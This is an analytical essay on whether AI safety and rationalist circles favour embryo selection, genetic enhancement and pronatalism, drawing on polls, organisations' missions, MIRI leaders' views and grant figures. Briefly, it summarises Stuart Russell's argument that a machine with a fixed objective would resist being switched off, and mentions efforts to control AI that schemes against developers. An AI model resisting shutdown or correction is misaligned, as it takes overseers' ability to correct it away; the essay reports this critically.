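The writer Nadia Asparouhova argues that the implications of effective altruism and concern about existential risk from AI lead towards antinatalism, the view that people should have fewer children or none. This is plausible, since someone who expects a catastrophe within twenty years may hesitate to have a baby, and someone who wants to do as much good as possible may feel that a child would take time and money away from that. The census gives little support to this prediction either, though it can't separate respondents who work on AI from the rest.

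### What the American public thinks

Any excess support for genetic selection among Rationalists has to be measured against a public that is itself fairly open to it. The most useful baseline comes from an experiment conducted on a nationally representative American sample in January 2022 and published in *Science* in 2023. Researchers compared three ways of improving a child's chance of attending a highly ranked college: a preparation course for the SAT admissions test, choosing among embryos by a genetic test, and editing an embryo's genes. Because they asked about selection and editing separately, their results show how much the method matters.

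The University of Washington's news release *Poll* reports that nearly 40% of respondents were interested in selecting an embryo. An article republished by the Genetic Literacy Project reports that about 28% would probably edit an embryo if it was safe. This gap of roughly ten percentage points is a reason not to use the 2016 LessWrong figures, which concern modification, as estimates of support for embryo selection. If the same pattern holds among rationalists, more of them would select embryos than would edit them.

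Public approval depends even more on the purpose of a test than on the method. In a 2024 survey of American adults led by researchers at Harvard Medical School, about three-quarters approved of screening embryos for the risk of physical diseases, but only about a third approved of screening for behavioural traits, which include intelligence.

Awad and colleagues found more support in August 2026, when 65% of 1,467 Americans said they would be willing to test embryos for low IQ. Parents who want to avoid an intellectual disability and parents who want an exceptionally clever child might both order this test, so the result doesn't show how many respondents want exceptionally clever children. The two groups would also use the test differently. Couples who pick the highest-scoring of five embryos gain an average of about 1.2 standard deviations in the score, while couples who only rule out the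 lowest and pick at random from the other four gain about 0.3, a quarter as much.

People can also be willing to test embryos and still have concerns about it. The Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative research institute in Washington, commissioned a YouGov poll in 2025 on the future of the family. Live Action, an anti-abortion group, reported that 80% of American voters did not want Silicon Valley to "hack" reproduction, but the finding it quoted was only that four in five respondents had "at least some concerns" about how people could use embryo screening.

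This poll is compatible with the one by Awad and colleagues. If 80% of the public have concerns and 65% would test for low IQ, at least 45% must belong to both groups, because the two shares add up to 145%. The polls had different samples and wording, so the 45% is only a rough guide. But it suggests that a large part of the public, perhaps the largest, is both worried about embryo testing and willing to use it.

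### How large the gap is

Different questions can create or hide a gap between two groups. The organiser of the LessWrong census gives an example in *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, which sets Astral Codex Ten's readers beside the American public. In one chart the readers seemed less concerned about AI than everyone else, which would be astonishing for that audience. The cause was that the General Social Survey had asked about AI taking people's jobs, while Alexander had asked about existential risk. (The organiser also warns that the analysis relied heavily on AI-written code and may contain errors.)

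The same mistake, comparing answers to different questions, could produce almost any conclusion about embryos. In a 2018 Pew survey, 19% of Americans thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to make it more intelligent. A critic of the Rationalists could compare that with the 95.9% of them who would consider modifying a child for at least some reason, and report a gap of 77 points, even though the Pew question covered only one controversial reason. A defender could report a gap of three points by comparing the 67.8% of Rationalists who accept editing for improvement with the 65% of Americans who would test for low IQ, but testing an embryo is different from editing it.

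The table shows the closest available matches. The public figure for disease prevention comes from a 2016 Pew survey, conducted the same year as the LessWrong survey. In the Pew survey, 48% of American adults said they would want gene editing that greatly reduced their baby's risk of serious disease.

| What people were asked about | Rationalists (2016) | American public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
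| Editing one's own child to prevent disease | 85.5% | 48% (2016) | About 38 points |
| Editing one's own child for improvement | 67.8% | 28% (2022) | About 40 points |
| Approving of others who edit for improvement | 74.3% | 19% (2018) | About 55 points |
| Selecting embryos for intelligence | No figure | Nearly 40% (2022) | Unknown |
| Wanting society to raise birth rates | No figure | No matching figure | Unknown |
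| Arguing in public for any of these | No figure | No figure | Unknown |

Each of the three known gaps between rationalists and the public is probably overstated because the survey questions differed. On disease, Pew described lowering the risk for an otherwise healthy baby, while the LessWrong organisers asked about stopping an inheritable disease, for which more people would accept editing. On improvement, the LessWrong question included the schizophrenia example and put no limit on the benefit, while the *Science* experiment offered only a better chance at college. On approval of others, Pew asked specifically about intelligence and offered "taking technology too far" as the alternative, while rationalists could approve of "improvement" with something less contentious in mind.

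The surveys differ in their respondents as well as their questions. Rationalists are younger than the public, and more of them are men and have degrees. Comparing them with young male graduates who had never heard of LessWrong would be fairer and would show how much of the gap comes from being a Rationalist, but none of the published surveys allows this. The gap in willingness to edit probably wouldn't disappear after accounting for these differences, but a true gap of 20 or 25 points would be as consistent with the evidence as one of 40.

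Rationalists were thus probably much more favourable than other Americans to genetic enhancement in 2016, and critics are right that the milieu is unusual in this respect. The implications for AI safety workers depend on how closely they resemble Rationalists. If their views on editing a child for improvement fall between those of the public and those of the 2016 respondents, the share willing to do it would be between 28% (the public's figure) and 68% (the respondents' figure). Any share in that range would measure private willingness, not the number of campaigners.

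### A survey that would settle the matter

The survey should cover the AI safety community in the narrow sense. A link posted on LessWrong would attract readers with no role in the field and miss safety staff who never visit the site. The researchers should instead start from a list of organisations, such as the one behind the 2025 headcount, and add government testing bodies, university groups, campaigns and the safety teams of AI companies. They would then draw names at random from each organisation, including enough policy staff and people outside California.

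About 400 survey responses would be enough to measure common opinions. A result near 50% would have a margin of error of about four points if the field has 1,100 members, and about five points if it has 3,000. Rare behaviour is harder to measure. If 8 of the 400 respondents were public advocates, the estimate would be 2%, with a plausible range from about 1% to 4%. That would still be precise enough to tell a small minority from a fifth of the field, which matters most in this dispute.

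Four questions would cover most of it:

1. "If you were already having IVF and a safe, free test were available, would you use it to choose an embryo?" A third of respondents, picked at random, would read that the test predicts serious disease, a third that it predicts very low intelligence, and a third that it predicts above-average intelligence.
2. "Would you edit an embryo's genes for the same purpose, if it were safe?"
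3. "Should your country try to raise its birth rate, try to lower it, or do neither?"
4. "In the past two years, have you argued in public for embryo selection, germline editing or higher birth rates, or given money, invested or worked to promote any of them?" Respondents would tick each activity and each cause separately.

Randomly splitting respondents on the first question would let the researchers compare attitudes toward avoiding low intelligence and seeking high intelligence without asking anyone three similar questions in a row. The fourth question would separate private tolerance from advocacy and funding. To measure over-representation, the researchers would ask the same questions of a comparison group of the same ages and education, ideally software engineers and policy staff in the same cities who don't work on AI safety.

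People may not answer candidly about a subject that could embarrass them or their employer. Social scientists sometimes use a list experiment for such topics. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, the other half see the same four plus the sensitive one, and everyone reports only how many they agree with. The difference between the two averages estimates support for the sensitive statement. But with 200 people in each half, the margin of error would be around 20 points, far too wide for a field this small. A promise of anonymity from an outside polling organisation would be more useful.

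Refusals could distort the result more than dishonesty. Suppose 1,000 workers are invited, 400 answer, and 8 of those are advocates. The true share is 0.8% if none of the other 600 are advocates, but 4.4% if advocates are three times as common among them as among those who answered. The researchers could narrow this range by checking the public writings of a random sample of those who didn't reply, since advocacy, unlike private opinion, leaves a record. They could also present the questionnaire as a general survey of the field's social and political views, so that people with strong feelings about embryo selection would not be the most eager to respond.

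A cheaper start would be to add the first and third questions to the next LessWrong census, whose organiser invites proposals from related communities. In 2024, 62 respondents considered themselves members of the AI alignment community without qualification. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and these respondents are not a random sample. But the organiser could at least compare their answers with those of other Rationalists. Nobody has published such a comparison since the question first came up in 2016.

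## What safety organisations and leading researchers say in public

Nobody has surveyed AI safety workers about embryo selection or birth rates, but their organisations publish their goals. If an organisation promoted embryo selection or larger families, donors and recruits would expect to read about it on its mission page or in its main policy statements.

### Twelve organisations

The table covers twelve well-known organisations, including small groups that test new AI models, a protest movement and three large AI companies.

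| Organisation | Stated purpose | Position on reproduction or enhancement in its mission and main policies |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Reducing large-scale risks from AI through research and advocacy | None |
| Future of Life Institute | Steering powerful technologies away from extreme risks | None, though it warns of gene-editing accidents |
| METR | Measuring whether AI systems could cause catastrophes | None |
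| Apollo Research | Detecting deception and scheming in AI systems | None |
| Redwood Research | Keeping AI under control even if it works against its developers | None |
| FAR.AI | Research and events to make advanced AI trustworthy | None |
| GovAI | Research and training on how to govern advanced AI | None |
| PauseAI | An international pause on building the most powerful AI | None |
| OpenAI | AGI that benefits all of humanity | None |
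| Anthropic | A safe transition to a world with transformative AI | None |
| Google DeepMind | Building AI responsibly for humanity's benefit | None |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Addressing the gravest dangers of smarter-than-human AI | None in its mission, but its leaders argue for enhancement |

Biology comes up in these documents mostly as a danger. The three companies' safety frameworks require tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute, which also works on nuclear weapons and biotechnology, worries about engineered pathogens and gene-editing experiments that go wrong.

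The field's best-known joint statement doesn't mention reproduction either. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People with opposing views on IVF and embryo testing could have signed it.

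### What silence can show

A mission page is good evidence of an organisation's aims, because a nonprofit that wanted to advance embryo selection would need biologists and donors and could hardly attract them without stating that aim. Eleven of the twelve organisations' mission pages do not mention changing how people reproduce, so it is very unlikely to be part of those organisations' purpose.

An organisation's public silence on embryo selection is almost no evidence of what its staff think, since METR would presumably have written the same mission whether 5% or 60% of its staff approved of embryo screening. It is also no guide to what leaders do with their own money, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has backed embryo editing.

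Some organisations that lobby governments may keep quiet about embryo selection because discussing it would lose them allies. Their silence alone is not enough to show this, since unrelated groups such as the Nature Conservancy also have no position on polygenic scores. A critic would need further evidence, such as internal documents, grants, or leaders who argue for enhancement under their own names, as some leaders at MIRI do.

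### Shulman and Bostrom's calculation

MIRI took an interest in embryo selection before most of the AI safety field existed. In 2013 it announced a paper on the subject that Carl Shulman wrote as a MIRI research fellow, with Nick Bostrom as co-author. Both men were central to AI safety, which was then a very small field. Bostrom directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and published *Superintelligence* in 2014, the same year the paper appeared in the journal *Global Policy*.

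Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, asked how much IQ parents could gain from embryo selection. The expected gain over an embryo picked at random is

gain = *m*(*n*) × *s*

where *s* is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among one couple's embryos, and *m*(*n*) is the average height of the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. They set *s* at 7.5 points, half the standard deviation of IQ in the general population. This is the value one gets by assuming that genetic effects which simply add up account for half the variation in IQ, and that half of that genetic variation occurs between siblings: 15 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 7.5.

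| Embryos to choose from | *m*(*n*) | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 |

The returns diminish quickly. Going from 10 embryos to 100 adds about seven points, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds five to six. A couple in ordinary IVF will rarely have even ten embryos to choose from.

The gains in the table are also upper limits, because they assume a test that captures all of the additive genetic variation, and real tests capture much less. In *Embryo selection*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern extended the calculation and found that choosing the best of ten embryos could add at most about 9 points using the common variants that such tests read. The best polygenic score of 2016 would have added about 3. With the scores available in 2019 and a typical number of embryos, the average gain was around 2.5 points,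 too small for anyone to notice in a particular child.

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection alone might have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. They expected much larger effects if it were combined with eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. A laboratory would pick the best embryos, turn their cells into new eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and pick again. Each round would take months rather than the decades of a human generation, and no child would be born until the last round. This procedure, called iterated embryo selection, was still hypothetical. MIRI had first described it in 2009.

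The abstract of *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) presents the paper as an analysis of feasibility, timing and social impact, and recommends nothing. A remark on policy in the journal's record of the paper is a forecast that public debate will intensify once people see genetic enhancement as imminent. Still, Shulman and Bostrom were not neutral observers. Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and had written about the ethics of enhancement for years, including in *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* (Bostrom and Roache, 2008), written with the philosopher Rebecca Roache. The 2014 paper is good evidence that two leading AI safety thinkers took embryo selection seriously, but much weaker evidence that they were campaigning for it.

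MIRI did not campaign for embryo selection in 2013 either. In *New Paper* (2013), it said that iterated embryo selection might be one of only two ways of making people smarter that could noticeably change the odds of getting safe AI first. The other was whole-brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain on a computer. But MIRI did not know whether iterated selection would improve or worsen those odds. Smarter people might be wiser and more careful, but they might also speed up AI more than safety, because work on AI is easier to divide among many researchers.

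### The case for smarter researchers

MIRI's two best-known figures are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, now the institute's president. Its chief executive, Bourgon (2024), wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that both thought humanity should stop attempting technical alignment at its present level of ability. In their view, it should instead enhance human minds and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. They raise the idea in chapter 13 of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and argue for it at length on the book's website.

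MIRI's *Why would making humans smarter help?* objects to a plan popular at AI companies, which is to have AI systems do the alignment research. It argues that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be clever enough to be dangerous, and that people would have no reliable way to check its answer. Smarter humans seem safer to MIRI because they would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else, and because the cleverest people alive today have ordinary social motives.

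Yudkowsky and Soares think today's alignment researchers lack more than raw problem-solving ability. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who could not tell knowing how to make gold from feeling that they knew. Scientists usually survive such mistakes and learn from them, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a mistake with superintelligence would kill everyone. They hope that people "one or two steps" above Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were fooling themselves, and would stop expecting ideas to work when they won't.

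They hedge this proposal more than their other claims. They call it very uncertain, though they think it is the most promising of many paths worth exploring. They admit that a team of enhanced people might try to seize power, and propose to reduce that danger by choosing visibly altruistic people, raising their intelligence slowly and placing them in a well-designed institution. All of this rests on a guess that greater intelligence brings greater self-knowledge. Nobody has observed a person two steps beyond von Neumann, and brilliant scientists have fallen for bad ideas often enough to make the guess doubtful.

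The plan also requires governments to stop AI development first, because enhanced researchers would need years or decades, which they wouldn't have in a race. MIRI's *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* answers with a flat no and compares the idea to building cyborg horses in 1908 to compete with the Model T. Yudkowsky and Soares think enhanced children would lose to superintelligent machines, which separates them from the investors in embryo editing who reportedly dream of children able to outsmart such machines.

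### Adults or future children

Yudkowsky and Soares leave the method of enhancement open, and their emphasis has varied. The 2024 strategy update used uploading, which would copy an existing person's mind, as its example. In a 2023 interview, Yudkowsky doubted there would be time for genetically engineered humans. Among several long shots, he also mentioned using brain scanners to train people to rationalise less.

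The book's website emphasises future children. The reading list in MIRI's *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* has seven works under germline engineering, including Shulman and Bostrom's paper, and two under adult enhancement, one on editing genes in an adult's brain and one on connecting brains to computers. In the longer argument for enhancement, Yudkowsky and Soares write of a "crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses". The phrase is partly a joke, but such people would first have to be conceived and grow up.

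The embryo tests now on sale would be nearly useless for this purpose, since even a perfect test would add only 11.5 IQ points with ten embryos under Shulman and Bostrom's assumptions. Getting well beyond von Neumann would take iterated selection or editing many genes at once, and nobody can yet do either safely in humans. The enhancement that Yudkowsky and Soares support is therefore much more ambitious than the polygenic screening that clinics offer.

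MIRI's plan does not require a higher birth rate. It calls for a limited number of exceptional researchers, whom a country could produce even while its population shrank. Citing MIRI as evidence of pronatalism in AI safety confuses producing these researchers with raising the birth rate.

### Policy or personal opinion

Enhancement is not official MIRI policy. MIRI (2024) described its mission as addressing the worst hazards of smarter-than-human AI. In the strategy update, Bourgon set out three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress towards such AI, public communication, and research, which he ranked below the other two. He attributed the enhancement plan to Yudkowsky and Soares by name, and said people at MIRI differed in how hopeful they were about it.

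The book's website makes it harder to treat support for human enhancement as only the private opinion of MIRI's president. MIRI's communications team assembled the online material, which uses "we" when supporting human intelligence augmentation and includes the statement that "humanity should be augmenting humans". The site also has a contact form for biologists, investors, regulators and possible funders of enhancement research, and offers to introduce them to one another.

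The idea also has some bearing on Yudkowsky's AI policy. In a 2023 article for *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs, but said he might allow one exception, for systems trained only on biology and not on text from the internet. He later connected this exception with making people smarter. Audiences also hear MIRI's name when he speaks on the subject. For example, *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, an episode of the podcast The Trajectory, introduces him as a researcher at the institute.

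Enhancement is best described as a conviction of MIRI's leaders that the institute helps them promote, while its own objectives concern AI. This is clearly the third of the five degrees of involvement set out earlier, arguing in public. The offer to bring funders and scientists together is a small step towards the fourth, although helping a donor find a biologist is different from paying the biologist. It is misleading to defend the field by quoting MIRI's mission statement without mentioning the contact form, or to call MIRI a eugenics organisation when nearly all of its work is on other things.

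Yudkowsky and Soares write that people who reject augmentation can still "shake hands" with them on shutting down frontier AI, and that the argument over whether to ban or subsidise augmentation can wait until the danger has passed.

### How much of the field agrees

MIRI's views are a poor guide to those of the rest of the AI safety field. In *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book for Asterisk, Collier describes the institute as increasingly isolated and says that most researchers in the field have important disagreements with it. She writes as a Rationalist who is herself worried about superintelligent AI. She also grants that most people in the field probably chose it because of Yudkowsky, in one way or another, so his influence on what others believe about enhancement could be larger than MIRI's size suggests.

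One of those disagreements removes the main reason for enhancement. Yudkowsky and Soares want smarter researchers because they think today's researchers cannot solve alignment. According to Collier, most people working on the problem expect AI to improve gradually enough for them to do useful work now and learn from existing systems. People who believe this have no need to wait for a smarter generation, though they may still approve of genetic enhancement for reasons unrelated to AI.

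Liking the book does not imply support for the augmentation plan either. The Center for AI Safety's *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters* lists it among key books and describes it as about why superintelligence would lead to extinction, without mentioning augmentation. Collier notes that the prominent bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz both recommended the book, though they disagreed on details and were much less certain of its main claim.

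The most common objection inside the wider circles is that embryo selection would take too long to help, because a child conceived today would not be doing research for 20 to 25 years. A commenter who works on alignment wrote under *Biological superintelligence a solution to AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that altering embryos could probably raise intelligence, but too late to help. Another commenter, under Bourgon's update, thought that iterated embryo selection might produce much smarter people within a century or two, but that they would still think a million times slower than machines. He preferred to regulate and stigmatise AI development.

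Advocates of enhancement partly accept the objection about time. *FAQ*, a post written to answer it, says it is true "to an extent". The disagreement is mostly about when AGI will arrive. If AGI is ten years away, a programme that starts with embryos is worthless as a safety measure. If it is 40 or 50 years away, or if governments halt its development for that long, having a generation of unusually able researchers ten years sooner might matter a good deal.

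These critics object to enhancement as a plan for AI safety, but many of them might not object to it as a choice for parents. Rejections on principle are rarer. In a comment on Bourgon's update, a forum user wrote that the right response to danger was to accept human limits. Like Torres, this user rejects transhumanism and wants smarter-than-human AI banned. The user was planning to campaign for AI limits and animal welfare.

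Evidence on how common support is comes mainly from supporters, and it conflicts. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (who posts online as TsviBT) is a former MIRI researcher who now runs a project to advance reproductive genetics. He wrote in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (TsviBT, 2025) that almost everyone whose thinking on existential risk he somewhat trusted seemed to favour human intelligence amplification. A few months later, he complained in *New cause area* (TsviBT, 2026) that the Effective Altruism Forum had very little discussion of the subject, and that searches for its usual names returned only a handful of results.

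Both reports can be true. People tend to trust those who think as they do, so the first describes a like-minded circle of unknown size. The second is stronger evidence because it comes from an advocate, who would have preferred to find many allies. If the field regarded the idea as part of its programme, people would have discussed it more on a forum where they argue about almost everything else. Still, the lack of discussion doesn't rule out that many readers mildly approve of the idea and give it no further thought.

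### Safety without enhancement

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most respected scientists in the field, makes his case for AI safety without appealing to genetics or birth rates, though Gebru accused him of having aligned himself fully with the TESCREAL bundle. He warns that people may lose control of AI systems that pursue their own goals, and that some people may use AI to carry out attacks or concentrate power. He proposes regulation and a different design called "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict but have no goals in the world. In 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. His plan does not depend on enhancing researchers' intelligence.

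Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, argues that the danger comes from giving machines fixed objectives. A machine that pursues a badly specified objective well enough will resist correction, since being switched off would stop it from succeeding. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he proposes machines that remain uncertain about what people want. Such a machine has a reason to accept being switched off, because the attempt is evidence that it may be doing something wrong. People can test this argument mathematically, and it does not depend on any view about embryo selection.

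In the same book, Russell also criticises one form of enhancement, the suggestion associated with Elon Musk that people should connect their brains to computers to avoid falling behind AI. He replies that if humans need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake. He was discussing implants, not genes, but the remark would apply equally well to redesigning children for the same purpose.

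When MIRI's Bourgon explained why machine-learning researchers had begun to take extinction risk seriously in 2023, he singled out the public statements of Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, as apparently pivotal. By MIRI's own account, the scientists who did most to persuade the profession gave warnings that had nothing to do with breeding or engineering smarter humans.

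Leading safety researchers publish even less about pronatalism than about enhancement. Few well-known researchers in the field have written for or against raising the birth rate. Bengio has said that concern for his children and grandchild changed how he felt about AI risk, but that concern is not a view about the birth rate. The safety arguments of Yudkowsky, Soares, Bengio and Russell do not depend on whether the world's population is growing or shrinking.

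## The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), one of the largest funders of AI safety, has also supported a pronatalist campaign and research on growing human eggs in the laboratory. Safety researchers who never write about birth rates may therefore share a donor with people who campaign to raise them. SFF publishes a list of its grants with recipients and amounts, so readers can calculate how much of its money went to such projects.

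The Survival and Flourishing Fund started in 2019 with about $2 million that came originally from Jaan Tallinn. It calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications, finds people to assess them and recommends grants, and a few donors provide the money. Tallinn alone funded the grants to reproductive and pronatalist projects. The fund says it is concerned with the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, but most of the money has gone to work on AI. The largest grant was $4 million in 2024 to Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, for its work on safe AI.

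### How several opinions become one grant

SFF chooses most of its grants through the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains how it works. Twelve recommenders evaluated the 2025 applications. For each application, a recommender draws a curve of how much good each additional dollar would do. For example, the first $100,000 might keep a research team together, while the tenth $100,000 might only pay for a nicer office. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each one direct more money. Software combines all the curves into suggested grants, and Tallinn can make some final adjustments.

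A simplified, hypothetical example shows how this differs from a vote. Suppose that Tallinn trusts two recommenders equally and lets each direct $1 million. One thinks the best use of the first $600,000 is a laboratory that grows human eggs, and the other thinks the laboratory is worthless. The laboratory gets $600,000, or 30% of the money, even though one of the two recommenders would have given it nothing. If both had to approve every grant, it would get nothing.

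SFF designed its process to favor projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes, and it warns that the results do not represent the group's "average" opinion. Recommenders may also support work outside the donor's own priorities. A grant is therefore good evidence that somebody on the panel was enthusiastic and that Tallinn was willing to fund the project. It is weak evidence that he shares the recipient's views, and even weaker evidence of the other recommenders' views.

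### Three clear grants

Three recipients on SFF's list clearly work on reproduction or birth rates.

| Recipient | Round | Amount | Share of that round | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronatalist.org | Second half of 2022 | $482,000 | 4.8% | Campaigns for more births |
| Church Lab Meiosis Team | First half of 2023 | $700,000 | 3.3% | Research on making human eggs from stem cells |
| Ovelle Bio | 2025 | $667,000 | 1.9% | A company developing lab-grown human eggs |

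The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave a grant to the Pragmatist Foundation, the charity of Simone and Malcolm Collins, for their campaign, Pronatalist.org. The grant is the most direct financial link between an AI safety funder and pronatalism. It was for general support, so the Collinses could spend it on any part of the campaign.

The other two grants, to the Meiosis Team and Ovelle, paid for biology. The Meiosis Team, in the laboratory of the Harvard geneticist George Church, was trying to get human stem cells in a dish to go through meiosis, the kind of cell division that halves the number of chromosomes to make an egg or a sperm. Ovelle wants to turn such research into a treatment, most obviously for women who have no usable eggs because of age, illness or cancer treatment.

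Lab-grown eggs would also remove the main limit on embryo selection by letting a couple choose among hundreds of embryos. Iterated embryo selection, the more speculative procedure that Shulman and Bostrom discussed, cannot work without such eggs. People who want much more intelligent children therefore have a strong reason to fund this research, but so do people who only want to treat infertility. SFF gave no reason for either grant beyond "general support", so counting both as money for genetic selection favors the critics' case.

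### Who wanted to fund Ovelle

SFF published more detail about the Ovelle grant than about the other two. In 2025 it divided its recommenders into a Main Track with six members and two specialised tracks with three each. The Freedom Track was for preventing concentrations of power, and the Fairness Track was for using AI to help people with little power. Recommenders on any track could support any eligible application.

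| Source of the recommendation | Total it directed | To Ovelle |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $14.97 million | $559,000 |
| Freedom Track | $13.99 million | $0 |
| Fairness Track | $1.8 million | $0 |
| Simulated average of all recommenders | $3.58 million | $108,000 |

The simulated average is a thirteenth, artificial recommender whose curves are the mean of the other twelve recommenders' curves. Ovelle had enough support to receive about 3% of the simulated average's money, but that support could have come from one or two very keen people, because a high enough score from one person raises the mean even if most others give a zero.

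Ovelle's grant, the one for human reproduction on the published 2025 list, also drew unusually strong opposition. Recommenders can publicly disown a grant, and at least two of them disowned this one. Of the nearly 90 grants on the list, most of them for work on AI, the only other one publicly disowned was $30,000 to a company called Zig Zag Technology, which a single recommender disowned.

Soares and Bourgon both sat on the Main Track, along with four other people, two of them anonymous. SFF has not published who backed which project, so their presence doesn't show that MIRI was behind the Ovelle grant. Soares may have strongly supported Ovelle, or he may have preferred to spend the money on stopping superintelligence. The recommenders could settle this by publishing their own ratings, which they are free to do.

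Ovelle received $667,000, more than the $548,000 that went to METR, one of the best-known AI testing groups, in the same round. But Ovelle's share of the total would have been smaller if Tallinn's budget had been larger. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists where an extra $5 million or $15 million would have gone. METR would have received up to $1.21 million more. Ovelle isn't on the list, which means that any increase would have been under $100,000 and under a tenth of what it had asked for. Either its supporters thought it had enough, or other projects had become more attractive to them.

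### Two doubtful grants

Two other grants might belong in the total. One is the $345,000 that SFF recommended for Whylome, Inc. in 2022, in the same round as the grant to Pronatalist.org. Whylome's name suggests that it works on genomics, but that field includes research on cancer as well as on intelligence, and SFF lists the grant's purpose only as "General Support". Without better evidence of Whylome's aims, the grant belongs in an upper estimate but not in the main count.

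The second is a $295,000 grant in 2026 to the Institute for Family Studies, an American research institute that promotes marriage and family life. One part of the institute, the Pronatalism Initiative led by the demographer Lyman Stone, studies why people have fewer children than they want and which policies might help. Its pronatalism is the conventional kind, concerned with marriage, housing and family policy, and has little in common with ranking embryos.

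The institute also works on technology policy. It has published polls on AI regulation and opposed attempts in Washington to stop American states from regulating AI. A donor worried about AI might want to support that work, especially since few safety organisations have much influence among conservatives. SFF has also funded the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, every year since 2023. This makes AI policy the likelier motive for the 2026 grant, though the grant is for general support and so also pays for the institute's birth-rate research.

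### The share of the money

The three clear grants come to $1.849 million, or 1.2% of the roughly $153 million SFF had given by the end of 2025. The fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* has totals for most rounds up to 2024. The $153 million also includes the remaining early round, the 2025 round and $16.6 million that a separate Initiative Committee gave in 2024.

The percentage changes little depending on how one counts the total. In 2023, Tallinn asked SFF to announce another $9.62 million from a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, alongside its own grants. Including that money lowers the share to 1.1%. About $9.7 million of the 2025 total was matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. If he had paid none of them, the share would be 1.3%.

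The choice of which grants to include matters more. Because the Institute for Family Studies received its grant in 2026, the last two rows of the table also include the $63.64 million that SFF expected to distribute in its main round that year. Some of that money came from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Coefficient Giving.

| Grants counted | Amount | Total given | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
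| Pronatalist.org only | $0.48 million | $153 million | 0.3% |
| The three clear grants | $1.85 million | $153 million | 1.2% |
| The three and Whylome | $2.19 million | $153 million | 1.4% |
| The three, including the 2026 main round in the total | $1.85 million | $217 million | 0.9% |
| All five, including the 2026 main round in the total | $2.49 million | $217 million | 1.1% |

Adding both doubtful grants slightly lowers the share, because the 2026 round was so large and so little of it went to reproduction. The Institute for Family Studies received less than half a percent of that round.

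SFF gave MIRI about $2.5 million for general support through 2025. MIRI's leaders promote enhancement, but nearly all of its work is about AI. Even if all of that money were counted as funding for enhancement, which would greatly overstate the amount, enhancement's share of SFF's grants through 2025 would rise only from 1.2% to 2.9%.

SFF has recommended more money for life extension, another old transhumanist cause. In its 2026 main round, it recommended about $2.1 million, including a matching pledge, for two groups that want to defeat ageing, the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation and Less Death Inc. That is more than the combined total of the three reproductive grants from all earlier years. About $1.9 million of it was Moskovitz's money. Critics are right that some of the same people fund both AI safety and transhumanist projects, but judging by these grants, the donors cared more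 about keeping existing people alive than about which people are born.

### The 2026 enhancement round

Until 2026, human enhancement projects competed with all other projects for money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That year the fund announced a separate round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment", with its own recommenders and a planned budget of $2–4 million from Tallinn. Even the lower figure is more than the three earlier grants combined.

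In explaining the round, the organisers warned that AI could replace the human species and quoted the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. They wrote that enhancement, especially of intelligence, "creates an alternative path for humans to keep pace with AI". This is much stronger evidence of the fund's own outlook than the earlier grants are, because the organisers made the argument themselves rather than passing on a recommender's enthusiasm.

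The argument also differs from MIRI's, which is about finding people who can solve alignment. SFF's organisers hope enhancement will help people stay economically competitive with AI, a hope Yudkowsky and Soares reject. Someone could easily accept one of these arguments and reject the other.

The round is broad, covering technical research on enhancement and philosophical research on how people should use it. The announcement lists clothing, antibiotics and eyeglasses as earlier examples of self-enhancement, but doesn't mention embryos or birth rates. SFF looked for recommenders who knew about AI-related human improvement, stem cells, mRNA treatments, brain-computer interfaces, or brain preservation and scanning. Only stem cells have an obvious connection with reproduction, so the $2–4 million is the most that reproductive genetics might get, assuming that the round keeps to its budget.

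SFF often distributes more than it estimates. In the 2026 main round, it distributed more than twice its highest estimate of $28 million, and it also went far over its estimate in the 2025 round.

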